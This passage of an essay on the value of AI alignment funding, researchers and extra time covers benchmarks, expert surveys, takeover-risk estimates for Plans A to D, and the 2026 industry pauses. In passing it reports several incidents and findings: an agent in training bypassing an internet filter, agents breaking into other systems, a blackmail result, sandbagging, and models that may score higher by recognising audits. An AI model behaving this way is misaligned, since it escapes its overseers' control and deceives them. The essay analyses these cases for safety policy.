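The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was about as good a measure of general ability as they were. Because people prefer clever answers, a company could train a bigger model, get a higher "alignment" score and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have the problem, and recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

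A correlation doesn't prove that capability causes the higher scores, because companies that can afford bigger models may also spend more on alignment. But the correlation on MT-Bench was still 64.2% among models that had only been pretrained, and some of those outscored many chat models that had received further training. A more important limitation is that both benchmarks measure whether people like a model's answers, which has little to do with whether it would hide its aims. A benchmark with a low correlation with capability isn't necessarily good either, since it may measure nothing useful.

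Developers now rely more on audits, which look for specific kinds of misconduct, and greater capability can't fully explain the results of these audits. The models that alarmed Leike in early 2025 were more capable than earlier ones and behaved worse. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5 on most measures of alignment, although Mythos 5 was stronger in biology and hacking. When Anthropic tested its models with its extra safeguards switched off, malicious instructions hidden in web pages succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% on the less capable Sonnet 5. This tests security more than what a model is trying to do, but it shows that a safety property can vary widely for reasons other than capability.

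Greater capability could still raise a model's audit score in two ways. The model may understand better what people want, which is a real improvement even if safety researchers didn't cause it. It may also be better at recognising when it is being audited, which could raise its score without making it any better aligned.

For someone deciding whether to fund alignment research, the useful figure is how much the research added to what would have happened anyway:

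return on research = (actual score − score expected from capability alone) ÷ cost of the research

Suppose a hypothetical developer spends $10 million on safety research and its model's safety score rises from 60 to 80. If the model's greater capability would have raised the score to 75 anyway, the research added 5 points, or half a point per million dollars. Crediting the research with the whole rise would make it look four times as productive. The estimate also depends heavily on what the score would have been without the research. If that could be anywhere from 70 to 79, the research added between 1 and 10 points, so the estimated return could vary by a factor of ten.

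The blackmail result comes closest to measuring the return on alignment work, but Sonnet 4.5 differed from its predecessor in many ways besides the new training data. Developers could measure the return more accurately by training two copies of the same model, one with the new data and one without, and recording how much the data cost.

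## How much would more money and more researchers help?

Nobody has measured how far a year of alignment research lowers the risk, so any forecast of what more funding would do rests on guesses. Christiano made one of the simplest in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He guessed that failing to align AI would make the future about 10% worse on average, and that this might fall to 5% if enough people understood the problem and had a good theory of it. He thought one extra person could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement:

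(10% − 5%) ÷ 1,000 = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

He called this "a good deal". Later in the interview he described the effort as a thousand people working full time for 20 years, or 20,000 person-years. On that reading, one person achieves 1 in 20,000 over 20 years, or about 1 in 400,000 per year of work.

He made up the 10% ("kind of a random number", he said), as he did his other figures in the interview. It covers only the danger from AI systems that don't try to do what people want, and excludes others such as misuse. It is also a loss of expected value, not a 10% chance of extinction.

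Technical researchers have done 3,000 to 4,000 person-years of work, about three quarters of it since Christiano spoke. The field will reach Christiano's figure of 20,000 person-years by around 2035 if it keeps growing by 21% a year, or by about 2050 if it stays at its present size.

Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave a similar estimate two weeks later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019). He saw a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without extra safety work, and thought such work might lower this to 30–40%, or to 10–20% at best. Both men guessed that a serious effort would roughly halve the danger, though they defined the danger differently and neither had data.

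Gleave also estimated how likely it is that extra effort would make no difference. He gave about a 10% chance that the problem is as hard as MIRI believes, in which case probably nothing can be done, and a 20–30% chance that AI researchers will solve it anyway unless they are completely careless. By these estimates, more money can change the outcome only in the remaining 60–70% of cases.

### Why one more person counts for more in a small field

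Christiano expected one person to matter because so few people worked on the problem. The reasoning relies on each doubling of effort being worth the same, as it is under the log-uniform prior. If a doubling lowers the risk by d, then adding one person to a field of n people lowers it by about

d ÷ (n × ln 2)

The table takes d to be one percentage point, which is an invented figure.

| Researchers already in the field | Fall in risk from one more |
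|---|---|
| 300 (alignment in 2022) | 1 in 21,000 |
| 730 (roughly the number now) | 1 in 51,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 690,000 |
| 100,000 (Aschenbrenner's guess for machine learning) | 1 in 6.9 million |

The alignment field's growth since 2022 has more than halved the value of adding one more researcher, even if the problem hasn't become harder. But adding one is still over a hundred times as valuable as adding one to a field the size of machine learning. These ratios don't depend on d.

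The formula overstates the benefit of adding researchers because it treats new researchers as equal to existing ones and ignores the delay before a larger staff adds much to the total work done. If nobody has a plan for solving the problem, d may also be close to zero, and then extra researchers would add little even though the field is small.

### What research money has bought elsewhere

Other fields have better data on what extra research achieved. Since 1971, the chip industry has doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

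Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage improvement per year divided by the number of researchers. In an earlier version of their paper (2017), they calculated that it had fallen by 6.8% a year for chips, which halves it about every ten years. Estimates of the total fall range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how the industry's research spending is counted. For corn, the research effort on better seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing at a fairly steady rate.

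This measure counts percentages, so it can make later researchers look worse than they were. Each doubling of a chip's transistors adds about as many as all the earlier doublings together. Whether the result applies to alignment depends on what progress means there. If developers have to keep halving a failure rate, they face the chip industry's problem. Going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million takes ten halvings. If each takes 100 person-years, the total is 1,000. If the first takes 100 and each later one takes 40% more than the last, the total is about 7,000. (All of these are invented figures.)

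Because alignment is a young field, extra researchers may help more than they would in an older one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because research grew so fast and used up the easier ideas. Alignment researchers have had less time to use up theirs. In cancer research, the years of life saved per published paper rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so each extra researcher in a field can, for a time, achieve more than the last. Nobody has similar data for alignment.

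Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. Economists model this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 3/4, which Bloom and colleagues use as a check on their results, doubling the staff multiplies output by 2^0.75, or about 1.7. They expect more duplication when a field doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. This matters for AI safety because its philanthropic funding may triple in 2026.

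These figures don't prove that money causes results, because funders tend to choose areas that are already promising. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by using the way the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Panels of scientists rank the applications in their own specialty. Each institute, which covers a disease or part of the body, then funds the best-ranked applications until its money runs out. Two research areas with equally good applications can therefore get different amounts, depending on how their ranks compare with those of other applications at the same institute.

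Azoulay and colleagues compared areas that had been lucky and unlucky in this way, and estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private firms, or roughly one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. So extra money produced extra results, even for applications near the cutoff.

More patents don't necessarily mean more cures, though, and the NIH mostly supports a mature science with many trained people. Nobody has done an equivalent study of alignment funding. Funders could run one by choosing at random among applications near their cutoff and comparing what the funded and rejected applicants achieved.

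### Apollo and the war on cancer

The US government tried to solve hard problems with a sudden, large increase in spending in both the Apollo program and the campaign against cancer, with very different results. Apollo landed people on the moon eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal in 1961. In 1971 President Nixon asked for an attack on cancer with the same "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (quoted in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*). The National Cancer Act, which he signed that year, aimed to eradicate the disease, a goal it has not met.

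Nixon's cancer programme cost $1.6 billion. According to Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016), critics were calling it a failure within ten years, and nearly 45 years later cancer was still the second most common cause of death in the United States. The original hope was that heavy spending on new chemotherapy drugs would end the disease, but Brickley reports in *The 21st Century War on Cancer* that even the keenest supporters of that spending soon admitted this was far off.

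The most useful difference between the two programmes is how much people knew at the start. In 1961 engineers had a complete theory of how a spacecraft moves, and rockets had already put people into space, so most of the work on Apollo could go into designing, building and testing. In 1971 biologists had not yet found the genes that can turn a normal cell cancerous, so drug developers were largely trying chemicals to see which killed tumours.

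The money spent on cancer research helped. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre and therefore not a neutral source, credits the programme with setting a direction that scientists still follow. Bloom and colleagues show that the death rate in the five years after a cancer diagnosis has fallen since 1975, most quickly around 1990. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of Gleevec, a very effective drug for one kind of leukaemia, which Novartis developed using decades of publicly funded research on mutations and cell signalling. Regulators approved it in 2001, thirty years after Nixon's speech.

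Two cases can't prove that missing science was the cause. Aberlin, in *Shooting for the Moon*, says that defeating cancer is simply many times more difficult than landing on the Moon, which might have been true even with better biology. Also, few people in 1954 would have said that the science was ready for Apollo, though that is easy to say now.

Still, the comparison is a reasonable guide to where more money would speed up alignment most. Stopping misbehaviour that testers can reproduce is close to Apollo, since developers know how to do it and mostly need staff and computing power. Predicting how a much stronger system will behave is closer to what curing cancer was in 1971. Money can help there too, but it would probably have to pay for basic research first, and nobody could reliably say when a solution would come.

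### How funders build a young field

Money can also bring in researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) studied how donors had tried to build up young fields, including bioethics, American geriatrics, environmentalism and the conservative legal movement. He concluded that donors had already tried most of the obvious methods, including workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, and that these often worked.

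Muehlhauser (2017) also covers two fields where growth went badly, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. According to one cryonicist, whose account may be biased, established scientists who studied the effects of cold on living tissue called cryonicists frauds and kept them out of professional societies. Alignment has largely avoided this kind of rejection, since well-known computer scientists take the problem seriously and leading AI companies employ alignment researchers.

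The Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology, which began in the 1930s before the field had a name, is a more encouraging case. By 1965, people it had supported had won 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for work in molecular biology, and the support had come on average about twenty years before the prize. However, someone choosing examples today will naturally remember this success and forget funding that failed.

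These histories show that donors can make a field larger and more respected. Several of Muehlhauser's cases are political or social movements, and gaining supporters is a large part of their aim. A technical field can gain supporters, journals and professors without getting much closer to solving its main problem.

### What is in short supply?

*Expert Survey* (2025), by Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, with Dolan and colleagues, lists three obstacles to progress: too little money, too few people with the right skills, and no agreement on which research would reduce risk the most. The balance between the first two has probably changed since the survey, which ran from December 2024 to March 2025, before Coefficient Giving doubled its yearly commitments. Of the 31 respondents who favoured the most popular kinds of work, five volunteered that the main obstacle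 was a lack of money to pay top talent. Coefficient now reports a shortage of people instead.

These complaints may be partly the same. AI companies compete for anyone who can run experiments on large models, so a nonprofit that can't fill a post may just be unable to match their salaries. More money would fix that, though some of it would only move people from a company's safety team to a nonprofit.

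Training new researchers takes experienced researchers' time. This year's fellowships may have about three trainees for every technical researcher. If only a quarter of those researchers can supervise, each supervisor would have about twelve trainees.

Training fellows could still be worth the time it takes. Suppose each fellow takes up 5% of a researcher's year and one in five becomes a researcher (both figures are invented). Training 2,250 fellows, about this year's expected number, would then use about 112 person-years, or 15% of the field's yearly work, and produce 450 new researchers. If they were as productive as their teachers, they would make up for that lost work within months. Some fellows also do useful research while they train. An early paper on "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, came partly from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars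 Program, one of the main fellowships.

New researchers also need someone to decide which projects are worth doing. Good research leaders are harder to train than good programmers, because they learn by running projects for years and seeing which ones fail. Coefficient's grant to Resolution backed Geoffrey Irving, who was already an experienced research director. If leaders are the main shortage, funders will find it easier to enlarge a few organisations than to start many, and the field's progress will depend more on a few people's judgement.

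Outsiders with money can easily buy ordinary computing power, but they can't buy full access to a company's unreleased models. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend subsidised access to the most advanced models. Even a safety team inside a rich company can run short of computing power, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

Money helps least when a problem is held up by a lack of ideas, as with P versus NP. O'Brien and colleagues' survey gives some evidence of where experts think extra money would achieve little.

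### What experts think $10 million could do

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The "importance" statement was that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The "tractability" statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

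| Research area | Importance | Tractability | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Finding abilities that a model hides or nobody has measured | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
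| Getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's control | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

Iterated distillation and amplification is Christiano's plan for people to use several copies of an AI system to help them train a slightly stronger one. This plan and the area above it in the table are both attempts to supervise systems on work that people can't judge. Respondents thought both were important but were close to neutral on whether $10 million would help. They were much more confident that it would help with tests and monitoring.

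The overall result is hopeful. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one area that they rated 4 or higher on both questions. But respondents were rating their own specialties, and few researchers are likely to say that $10 million would achieve nothing in their own area.

The exact ranking means little. O'Brien and colleagues score each area by multiplying its two averages, and forecasting new abilities comes first with 21.25. If one of its four tractability ratings had been two points lower, it would have come fifth. Their list of the 15 most promising areas also includes two that fall below the minimum of 4 they set for tractability.

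The survey's definitions also favour some kinds of work. Tests produce measurable results within two years, which a theory of how to supervise superintelligence probably wouldn't. The threshold for severe harm is far below human extinction, which helps explain why testing whether models could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons ranks second. So the survey is better evidence about making the next few models safer than about aligning superintelligence.

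### How much should a country spend?

Spending a lot of money on a problem can be worthwhile even if each dollar does little, as long as the stakes are high enough. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Bloom's co-authors, models this trade-off for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million at which US agencies commonly value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

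His main case assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. The assumption that matters most here is how effective the spending is. Jones supposes that one full year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be removed:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^g

Here g is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. Optimal spending in the model balances what people give up today against the value of the lives saved. It comes to 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which makes g 1.58 and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Giving some weight to future generations raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

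Jones has no data on how effective the spending would be, so he tries a wide range of values.

| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP |

The best budget is zero if money does very little, but it is also smaller if money does a great deal, because less is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1% in 65% of them. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

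Christiano's guess implies that money is far more effective than this. If a person-year costs $500,000 (an invented figure), his 20,000 person-years would cost $10 billion and halve the risk. In Jones's main case, the first $10 billion would remove about 0.01% of the risk. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 4,000, so neither the 15.8% nor the "1 in 20,000" is reliable enough to treat as a measurement. Both men do conclude that more spending would be worthwhile.

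The model also assumes that the country can use the money immediately. At $500,000 per person-year, $310 billion would pay for 620,000 researchers, while technical AI safety has about 730. Jones's figure covers every way of reducing the danger, including defences against engineered viruses, so alignment research would get only part of it. The figure supports spending much more than today, but it doesn't show how quickly the field could grow without wasting the money.

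### Could safety money make AI more dangerous?

Some people object that alignment research can speed up the arrival of the systems it is meant to make safe. The usual example is RLHF, which Christiano and his colleagues developed as a step towards alignment. It also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use, and those products attracted investment that paid for stronger models. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey had a similar worry about forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, because a company could use the forecasts to decide what to build next.

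Christiano replied in 2023 that RLHF had only a small effect on the pace of AI, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful. What would have happened without RLHF is hard to check. A more general reply is that AI companies already spend so much that a typical safety project can't speed them up much. At $500 billion a year, they spend $10 million about every ten minutes. If a $10 million safety project sped up AI only as much as $10 million of the companies' own spending, it would bring dangerous systems about ten minutes closer.

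If dangerous systems arrived ten minutes sooner, the alignment field would lose very little work. If its technical staff keeps growing at the present rate, it will have about 1,900 people in five years, who together will do roughly five person-years of work a day. A project that adds 20 person-years of useful alignment research would therefore have to bring dangerous systems forward by about four days to cancel its own benefit. It would have to speed up AI more than 500 times as much per dollar as AI companies do.

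An unusually good idea in alignment research might speed up AI development, and RLHF may have been one. This objection to funding alignment therefore applies mainly to research that makes models more useful to paying customers, and little to work such as catching a model that hides its aims. Funders can also ask whether a project would go ahead without them. If a company would pay for it anyway because it improves a product, a grant does little to improve safety or speed up AI development, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

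## How much would more time help?

Money can pay for more people to work at the same time, but some jobs have steps that must be done in order. Translating a long book is parallel work, since ten translators can take a tenth each and finish in about a tenth of the time. Breeding wheat is serial work, since a breeder who needs eight generations has to wait for eight harvests no matter how many assistants she hires. If alignment is mostly parallel, a bigger field could make up for a short deadline, but extra staff can't make up for the lack of time if an essential part of the work is serial.

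### Why years might matter more than staff

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that an essential part of alignment research is serial. In his example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people are available. Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and 4,000 people would take just as long.

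If dangerous AI is 26 years away in this example, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if the same work completes all 900 parallel person-years. Soares was criticising researchers who make AI more capable and defend their work by saying it helps alignment even more. He thought they were giving up scarce serial time to get parallel work done a little sooner.

He expects theory to be the serial part. Thousands of people can observe how today's models behave at once, but a new theory may need one person to think for years. He also believes that fields such as quantum physics advanced when a new generation learned a flawed framework thoroughly and then replaced it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, talented people who join in the final five years would come too late.

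Soares made up the numbers, and he bases his claim that the long pieces exist on his own reading of the history of science. A commenter pointed out that his examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering sped up greatly in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, though it could use a huge number of engineers once someone had worked out a framework.

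Soares has also said that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish the work in a quarter of the time. Each talented newcomer tends to start a new line of research instead of advancing an old one. Separate lines still help if one might turn out far better than the others. In one simulation of this, the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But each attempt needs a minimum amount of time.

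Better tools can also turn serial work into parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory. They have to find, build and test a change, then repeat the process several times. With an accurate simulator, they could test many changes at once. Language models have done something like this for alignment, because many teams can now test ideas on real systems at the same time. But nobody has a simulator of a superintelligence, so predicting how one would behave may be as serial as before.

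### Why late years might be worth more

Many researchers think the most useful work needs capable models to experiment on. If so, the last years before superintelligence are much more useful than the first. A commenter on Soares's note gave an example from interpretability. People can make little sense of the features that a small network learns for reading handwritten digits, but they can mostly understand those in a much larger network for recognising photographs. Researchers would not have discovered this by spending more years on the small network.

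A participant in another online debate guessed that ordinary machine learning research, done very well and in huge amounts at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. He thought much of that work would be far easier with powerful AI systems to study. Anthropic has described a process that fits this view. Its researchers would audit a model repeatedly during training, and if they found signs of misalignment, return to an earlier stage and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain why the problem seemed intractable. This process needs a model to audit, so nobody could have completed it ten years early.

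Soares answers that people will have only a few years once such models exist. He could be right even if the experimenters are right about where the useful work is. If both are right, the best kind of extra time would be a long period in which AI systems are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them but too weak to take over.

### When early work wins

The philosopher Toby Ord had already considered the timing of such work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for doing it later is that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone might spend a decade on one part of AI safety and then learn that it was unimportant, that other researchers would have solved it anyway, or that new tools had made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than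 a tenth of the same work done later.

Language models have since shown what he meant, because pretraining on human text changed the problem of teaching human values to AI systems.

Ord argued that early work is more valuable when its benefits last or grow. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner helps more. Training is useful for the rest of a career, and he thought an hour spent attracting people to a cause could lead to a hundred hours of later work. Serial research, whose steps must be done in order, also has to start early enough to finish, but Ord was least sure about this factor. The examples he knew from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most, far less than the 25 years that Soares later imagined.

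Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he had about 25 years in mind. Recruiting is less valuable when there is less time. If the value of an hour spent on recruiting grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese found for technical staff, that hour would be worth 45 hours of research after twenty years but only 2.6 after five. If superintelligence could arrive around 2030, Ord's reasoning now favours direct research much more than it did in 2014.

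Direct research can also help a field grow. A commenter told Ord that interesting results attract people who want to do research, unlike talk about research, which attracts people who like to talk. Ord had already made a similar exception for early work that gives a subject academic credibility.

More time would bring drawbacks as well as benefits. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a world in which companies fully automate AI research only by the end of 2045. The safety community would have had twenty more years to understand the problem and build up resources, but it might have trouble spending its money well because the field could be crowded or the leading developers could be in China.

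### Seven years instead of five

A rough calculation can show what two more years would add if all the work were parallel. It starts from Dearnaley's guess that alignment is 10% done and assumes that the field has always grown by 20% a year. The total work done then also grows by 20% a year:

after five years: 10% × 1.2⁵ = 25%

after seven years: 10% × 1.2⁷ = 36%

The last two years add 11 percentage points, which on this estimate is more than the whole field has achieved so far. They add this much because the field would be at its largest then. The next table uses the same method with different rates of future growth.

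| Growth per year from now | Done after five years | Done after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 23% |
| 20% | 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 40% | 82% |

So money and time each make the other more useful. Two extra years add 4 points for a field that has stopped growing and 42 points for one that grows by 50% each year.

The gain looks smaller if only a complete solution counts. With the earlier assumption that alignment could need anything up to 350 times the work done so far, the chance of success within five years was 16%. Within seven, it is 22%:

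ln(1.2⁷) ÷ ln 350 = 1.28 ÷ 5.86 = 22%

In Soares's example, two more years save the project only if the deadline would otherwise have fallen between 23 and 25 years away, so they usually make no difference. If researchers don't know when the deadline is, the chance that two more years will save the project is the chance that the deadline would have fallen in that range.

### Greenblatt's plans

These calculations assume that people would use extra time much as they use it now. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the risk of an AI takeover under a range of plans, each with a different amount of political will. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, summarises the two ends of the range. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures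 in place. Greenblatt put the risk under this plan at about 45%. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, which he estimated would carry a risk of about 7%.

These are one researcher's judgements, and they have already changed. In July 2026 AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote with five others. It is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By then he put the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D. The 7% required a nearly ideal version of Plan A.

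*AI 2040* also covers the plans in between. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how much time each plan would allow between the first AI that fully automates coding and the first that could take over. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's explainer written with help from AI, gives Lifland's figures, which assume that governments or companies start each plan in early 2029.

| Plan | Who slows down | Time available | Lifland's risk of takeover |
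|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China, under an agreement that each can verify | About 6 years | 28% |
| B | The US, after sabotaging China's AI projects to widen its lead | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+ | American companies, under domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% |
| C | The leading company, which gives up some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% |
| D | Nobody | About 1 year | 75% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. His co-authors differ widely on how dangerous the race is, with estimates of the risk under Plan D ranging from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project). Their estimates for Plan A are closer together, at 19% to 30%.

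Comparing the rows suggests that time is only part of the benefit. Plan C allows about five weeks more than Plan D, yet Lifland puts the risk under Plan C 15 points lower. Most of that difference must come from what people do with the time. Plan D assumes that companies may spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Plan C assumes that the leading company is responsible and that its managers will make very large sacrifices to prevent an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months.

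Lifland also allows for far more safety research during the dangerous period under Plan A, with one million researcher-years compared with 200 under Plan D. That is 5,000 times as much, or about 12 doublings, and the risk is 47 points lower. If the extra computing power and the international agreement contributed nothing to that drop, each doubling of research would lower the risk by about 4 points.

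Greenblatt put the risk at 19% under Plan A and about 20% under Plan C. The two figures come from different parts of *AI 2040* and may not assume the same conditions. If they do, several more years of verified slowdown would add almost nothing to what a careful company could achieve alone.

Some safety measures need no extra research time. According to the CeSIA essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, used to think alignment needed a brilliant new insight. He now thinks about forty known measures, none of which seems very hard, would remove much of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have time or be willing to adopt. The essay also cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' safety practices. The best company, Anthropic, scores 35%, and a company that copied every good practice in the industry would score 59%. The essay's author campaigns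 for more political engagement and says readers should discount his argument for that reason.

### The calls and pauses of 2026

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for an extra year or two in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

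By the calculation above, alignment would be 30% done with six years instead of 25% with five, and 36% done with seven. That is a useful gain, but Amodei's request is closer to Plan C+ than to Plan A. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. As the news agency ANI reported, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, which alone don't slow anything down.

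In August, the AI Futures Project published more specific proposals. One was that companies should automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Another was that they should reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety work that others can inspect. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the leading laboratories spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development. He said that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race and leave more for safety research and customers.

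Two companies paused some work that summer, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

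Two weeks is very little research time. About 730 technical safety researchers do 28 person-years of work in two weeks, less than 1% of what the field has done so far. The field gained even that much time only if the pause delayed dangerous AI everywhere by two weeks, which is doubtful because other developers were still training models.

The companies seem to have used the time mainly to improve security and containment, which is worthwhile but different from learning how to align a stronger model. The improvements were also incomplete. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models and,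 according to the Associated Press, would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

Such a condition is more useful than a fixed number of weeks because it links the delay to a result. Its usefulness depends on who decides whether the company has met it, and here the company decides for itself.

### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals will continue. If only careful companies pause, the others will catch up, and the first superintelligence may come from someone who cares less about safety. Plan A is meant to prevent this by making cheating detectable. Training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make, and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the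 scenario, explains that the US and China would inspect each other's data centres. He thinks China might agree because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

The plan's proponents estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country which hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. But the plan depends on an agreement that doesn't exist, and even they put the chance of Plan A happening at only 3% to 15%. A slowdown in one country might still help a little. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies developed stronger models more slowly, Chinese developers would have fewer such models to copy from.

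Another objection is that computing power would accumulate during a pause. Factories would go on making chips, and when the pause ended, developers could use all of them at once and advance faster than if they had never stopped. A sudden jump would be especially dangerous if alignment depends on small steps from one model to the next. To prevent this, Plan A proposes controlling the supply of new chips and raising the permitted level of capability gradually. It also steers developers towards bigger data centres instead of better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it leaks.

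That answer works for a limited time, because training a dangerous model will take less and less equipment as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander accepts that once a university's computers are enough to train one, nobody could enforce such an agreement without very intrusive controls.

A delay would also postpone the benefits of AI, including medical treatments that could save people alive today. Alexander takes this seriously because he thinks holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. But he expects AI below the level of superintelligence to bring most of the early benefits, perhaps including cures for cancer by 2035. His optimism depends on economic forecasts that critics doubt. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute suspected that the scenario's 50% growth in one year was "science fantasy".

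Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during a delay, and a trustworthy superintelligence might have prevented them. Another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than these dangers add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first year of delay cuts the risk from AI by 5 percentage points and each later year cuts it by half as much as the one before. If the other dangers add 0.2 points a year, the fifth year is still worthwhile because it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.3 points, but the sixth isn't because it cuts it by only 0.16. Alexander thinks the actual risks allow for decades of delay, but not centuries.

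### If alignment needs decades

People who agree with Soares want much more than a year or two. He described even the 25 years in his example as very optimistic. One commenter on his note hoped for about thirty years, long enough to produce adults with greatly enhanced intelligence who could work on alignment. MIRI's governance researchers want governments to build the means to halt advanced AI development, and think an eventual halt is the most credible way to avoid extinction.

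This isn't because they demand perfect safety. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Soares's note, Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AI system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks present methods fall far short of even that standard.

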